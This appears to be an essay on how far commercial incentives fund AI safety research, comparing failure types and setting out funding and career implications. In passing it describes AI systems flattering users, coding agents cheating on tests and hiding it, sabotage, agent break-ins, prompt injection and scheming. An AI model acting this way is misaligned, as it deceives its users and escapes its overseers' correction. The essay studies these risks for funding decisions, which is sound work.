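They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight categories by title and abstract. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

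The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before a model's release. Universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', covered high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because a company that documents its product's harms may help people sue it. They also blame concern about existential risk, which they think draws researchers' attention to the model and away from how people use it.

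This is good evidence that companies study more than their deployed products, but weaker evidence that they study catastrophic failures. The study's alignment category includes preventing deception, but also making models functional and helpful, which customers pay for. Paper counts are also a poor guide to spending. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies use such systems widely.

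The counts for individual topics fit commercial incentives better than the totals do. Universities published about 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies. On factual and coding errors, which annoy customers, the companies published nearly as many papers as the universities, 24 to 28. On misinformation, which often harms people other than the customer, the companies published 8 and the universities 53. The gap was almost as large in medicine, at 9 to 53, so third-party harm can't fully explain the pattern.

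Because companies leave some research unpublished, Delaney and colleagues also considered what companies had reason to study. They looked at three incentives: reputation, regulation and making products more useful. They concluded that three areas might progress slowly without outside support:

- multi-agent safety
- safety by design, such as systems with formal proofs that they will behave in certain ways
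- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned in order to study them

The forecast for model organisms already looks too pessimistic. A little over a year after it was made, Anthropic published model organism experiments on how cheating can lead to sabotage. Delaney and colleagues left the values of companies' staff and leaders out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how those values would affect research priorities. That omission may explain the mistake, and it suggests that commercial incentives alone don't reliably predict what a company with many safety-minded employees will do.

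### The cases side by side

The table applies the four questions from the start to the failures in the case studies, and its answers are rough judgements. It leaves out written reasoning and AI research assistants, which are tools for working on several failures at once.

| Failure | Who is harmed? | Does it show early? | Will today's fixes work on more capable models? | Would companies have done the work anyway? |
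|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring instructions | Customer | Yes | Doubtful once people can't judge the answers | Probably, but later |
| Flattery | Customer | Only when extreme | Doubtful, for the same reason | Only for extreme cases |
| Cheating by coding agents | Customer | Often | Unclear, since models may learn to hide it | Mostly, but perhaps not the fixes that prevent sabotage |
| Prompt injection | Customer | Yes, once attacks are common | Partly, through limits on what agents can do | Mostly |
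| Biological misuse | Third parties | No | Unclear | Mostly not |
| Break-ins by agents | Third parties | Yes, but weeks late | Doubtful if agents keep finding flaws | Partly, after an attack |
| Scheming | Potentially everyone | No | Mostly not | Mostly not |

Companies usually protect customers and neglect everyone else, but flattery and the agent break-ins are exceptions. Who suffers the harm may matter less than whether anyone notices it and can trace it to a product.

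Applying the earlier formula for effective effort to each failure gives a separate ratio for each. The next table assumes 100 units of capabilities work and 1 unit of direct safety effort, divided among three failures. The numbers are illustrative, but the relevance rates follow the pattern in the cases.

| Failure | Direct effort | Relevance rate | Hidden budget | Effective effort | Capabilities work per unit of effective effort |
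|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring instructions | 0.2 | 3% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 31 |
| Biological misuse | 0.4 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 125 |
| Scheming | 0.4 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 |
| All three added together | 1.0 | 3.5% | 3.5 | 4.5 | 22 |

In the bottom row, counting the hidden budget reduces the ratio from 100:1 to 22:1, but most of that improvement comes from the problem with the strongest commercial incentive. For scheming, the ratio is still 200:1.

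### When effort on one failure helps with another

Adding the rows assumes that work on one failure makes up for a lack of work on another. This is true when the two problems are substitutes, meaning that work on one also covers the other.

Suppose businesses put 9 units of effort into protecting their agents from prompt injection, and safety researchers put 1 unit into restraining agents that have harmful goals of their own. If all 10 units go into programs that block forbidden actions, which help against both problems, the safety researchers get ten times the protection their own unit would have provided.

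Two problems are complements when people have to solve both to be safe. Suppose instruction-following gets 9 units of effort and scheming gets 1, and that neither kind of work helps with the other. If overall safety depends on whichever problem gets less, the effective effort is

min(9, 1) = 1

Another unit spent on instruction-following achieves nothing, while another unit spent on scheming doubles the effective effort.

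The minimum is an extreme case, but a milder version leads to the same advice. If there is a 90% chance of solving the first problem and an independent 10% chance of solving the second, the chance of solving both is 9%. Raising the first chance by ten percentage points increases the chance of solving both to 10%, while raising the second by the same amount increases it to 18%.

Many pairs of problems probably lie between these extremes, and where they fall can depend on the method used. Removing opportunities for cheating from a training environment may reduce both cheating and sabotage. Training an agent to hide its cheating would please customers for a while but make sabotage harder to detect.

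When two safety problems are complements, solving only the commercial one can make things worse. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. A system in the valley is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for society. In an illustrative case, a product would earn its developer $5 billion a year, but everyday failures would cost the developer $6 billion, so it stays off the market. Fixing only those failures would make the product profitable to release, exposing third parties to an expected $20 billion of harm that the developer wouldn't pay for.

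Alignment work then reduces the everyday failures to $1 billion and the harm to third parties to $10 billion. The product is much safer, and the developer now makes $4 billion by releasing it. But third parties bear $10 billion of expected harm that they would have avoided if the product had stayed too unreliable to sell. Unless customers gain at least $6 billion, the alignment work has left the world worse off.

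The forum post *When is AI safety research harmful* makes a similar argument about household robots. Early robots would be unprofitable without basic safety research because they would kill babies while cleaning houses, but with it they might look safe until they became much more capable. Guest and colleagues think governments could reduce the danger by licensing releases and blocking those that pose more risk than society will accept. So the value of a commercial spillover depends partly on laws that companies may oppose.

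### AI safety compared with other causes

Large indirect spending on AI safety doesn't necessarily make it a lower priority than other causes. Benjamin Todd noted in a comment on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that most causes get some indirect help. AI safety therefore falls in the ranking only if its spillovers are unusually large. Another commenter thought it would be weird to stop calling animal welfare neglected because of this kind of indirect help.

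How much a hidden budget reduces the value of extra work depends on its size relative to the direct budget. Under logarithmic returns, a hidden budget equal to AI safety's direct budget halves the value of extra work. If biomedical research contributes ten times as much to preventing ageing as the field's own small budget does, effective effort is eleven times the direct effort, and extra direct work on ageing is worth one-eleventh of what it first seemed. Correcting both figures would make both causes less attractive but would move AI safety up relative to ageing research.

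Todd thought this effect should be greatest for causes that look small, because a modest amount of outside help can exceed a tiny direct budget. He therefore expected the correction to make AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, but perhaps not relative to global priorities research, a small field that studies how to do the most good. Direct spending on AI safety has grown greatly since he wrote this in 2020. If the hidden budget has grown more slowly, the correction for AI safety is now smaller.

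### What funders and job-seekers can do with this

People who accept the hidden-budget claim sometimes conclude that donors should give to other causes. To justify that, they would have to show that AI safety's spillovers are unusually large and that they reach its most serious problems, and the cases don't much support the second condition. It is easier to argue that donors should stay in AI safety but avoid paying for what companies would do anyway. Many critics of the claim give the same advice.

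Guest and colleagues recommend that governments, foundations and other institutions that try to act in the public interest favor the alignment work that most reduces large-scale risks relative to how much it increases AI's usefulness. Companies already have strong incentives to make AI useful, so a public grant for that purpose may replace money they would have spent anyway. Work that mainly reduces risk is more likely to have easy opportunities left. Guest and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in it because they face competition, because it is hard to see that a rare disaster has become less likely, and because the harm falls on others.

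Their examples of promising work include making AI systems honest and averse to gaining power, detecting unusual behaviour, and building model organisms. They don't tell funders to support only these areas. Experts disagree about which work reduces risk the most relative to its usefulness, and some reviewers disputed the examples. The best opportunities also run out as budgets grow, so a large funder may reasonably support work with some commercial value.

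Guest and colleagues also warn that large funding programmes with vague definitions of safety could end up paying for capabilities research. They suggest asking applicants to explain exactly how a project reduces risk, and having outside experts look for flaws in the explanation.

A different response is to move money from technical research to policy. In a review commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens focused on policy advocacy over technical safety research, mainly because advocacy was much more neglected. Companies and philanthropists were already funding the research. He said he hadn't seriously tried to measure the difference. The review's summary, written by Rethink Priorities, gives a quick estimate that putting safety ideas into practice receives less than 10% as much money as research.

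Companies also spend money on policy, but Dickens thinks most of it goes to opposing safety regulation. If he is right, the hidden budget for policy is negative, because direct advocates have to overcome the industry's lobbying instead of getting help from it.

Technical research can still help with policy. Critch argued that governments find it hard to demand something when companies can say nobody knows how to do it. That excuse is less convincing if researchers have already published a method. This was one of his reasons for valuing interpretability and accountability research highly. The argument also gives public funders a reason to support methods before there are buyers.

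Strauss and colleagues would direct outside attention to a different gap, the effects of AI products on their users. Companies have the best data on those effects and the least incentive to publish the findings, so Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have secure access to records of how deployed systems behave. Someone who worries mainly about extinction may consider this a lower priority, but the same records could help researchers find early signs of serious misuse.

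The hidden-budget claim is a reason for people choosing a career to ask who would do a job if they didn't. A company that needs engineers to make its assistant more reliable will probably hire somebody else if one applicant declines, but a two-person agent foundations group might not find a replacement. Some neglected jobs are also inside companies, like the work on Anthropic's biological classifiers, so whether a job is neglected depends more on the problem than on the employer.

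Critch also distinguished between areas that need more ideas and areas where people can learn. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said a job in robustness could teach someone to think about how a whole society adapts to change, even though companies would never neglect it. He told people who wanted an exciting career to go into interpretability right away, because they would be in high demand within ten years. By his forecast, that demand will also make the field less neglected, so people who entered early may eventually do more good by applying their skills to a problem that companies still won't pay for.
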